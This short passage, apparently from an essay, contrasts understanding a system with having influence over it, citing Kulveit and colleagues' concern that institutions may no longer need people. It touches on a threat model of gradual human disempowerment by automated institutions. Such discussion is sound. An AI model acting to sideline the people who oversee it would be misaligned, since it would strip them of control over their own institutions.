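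Understanding a system is also separate from having influence over it. Most voters can't explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can vote out a government when prices rise. Workers may understand why a company is replacing them and still be unable to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about the workers' position, in which institutions no longer need people, and better explanations wouldn't change that. But people who can't follow a law or a budget will struggle to know which part to oppose.
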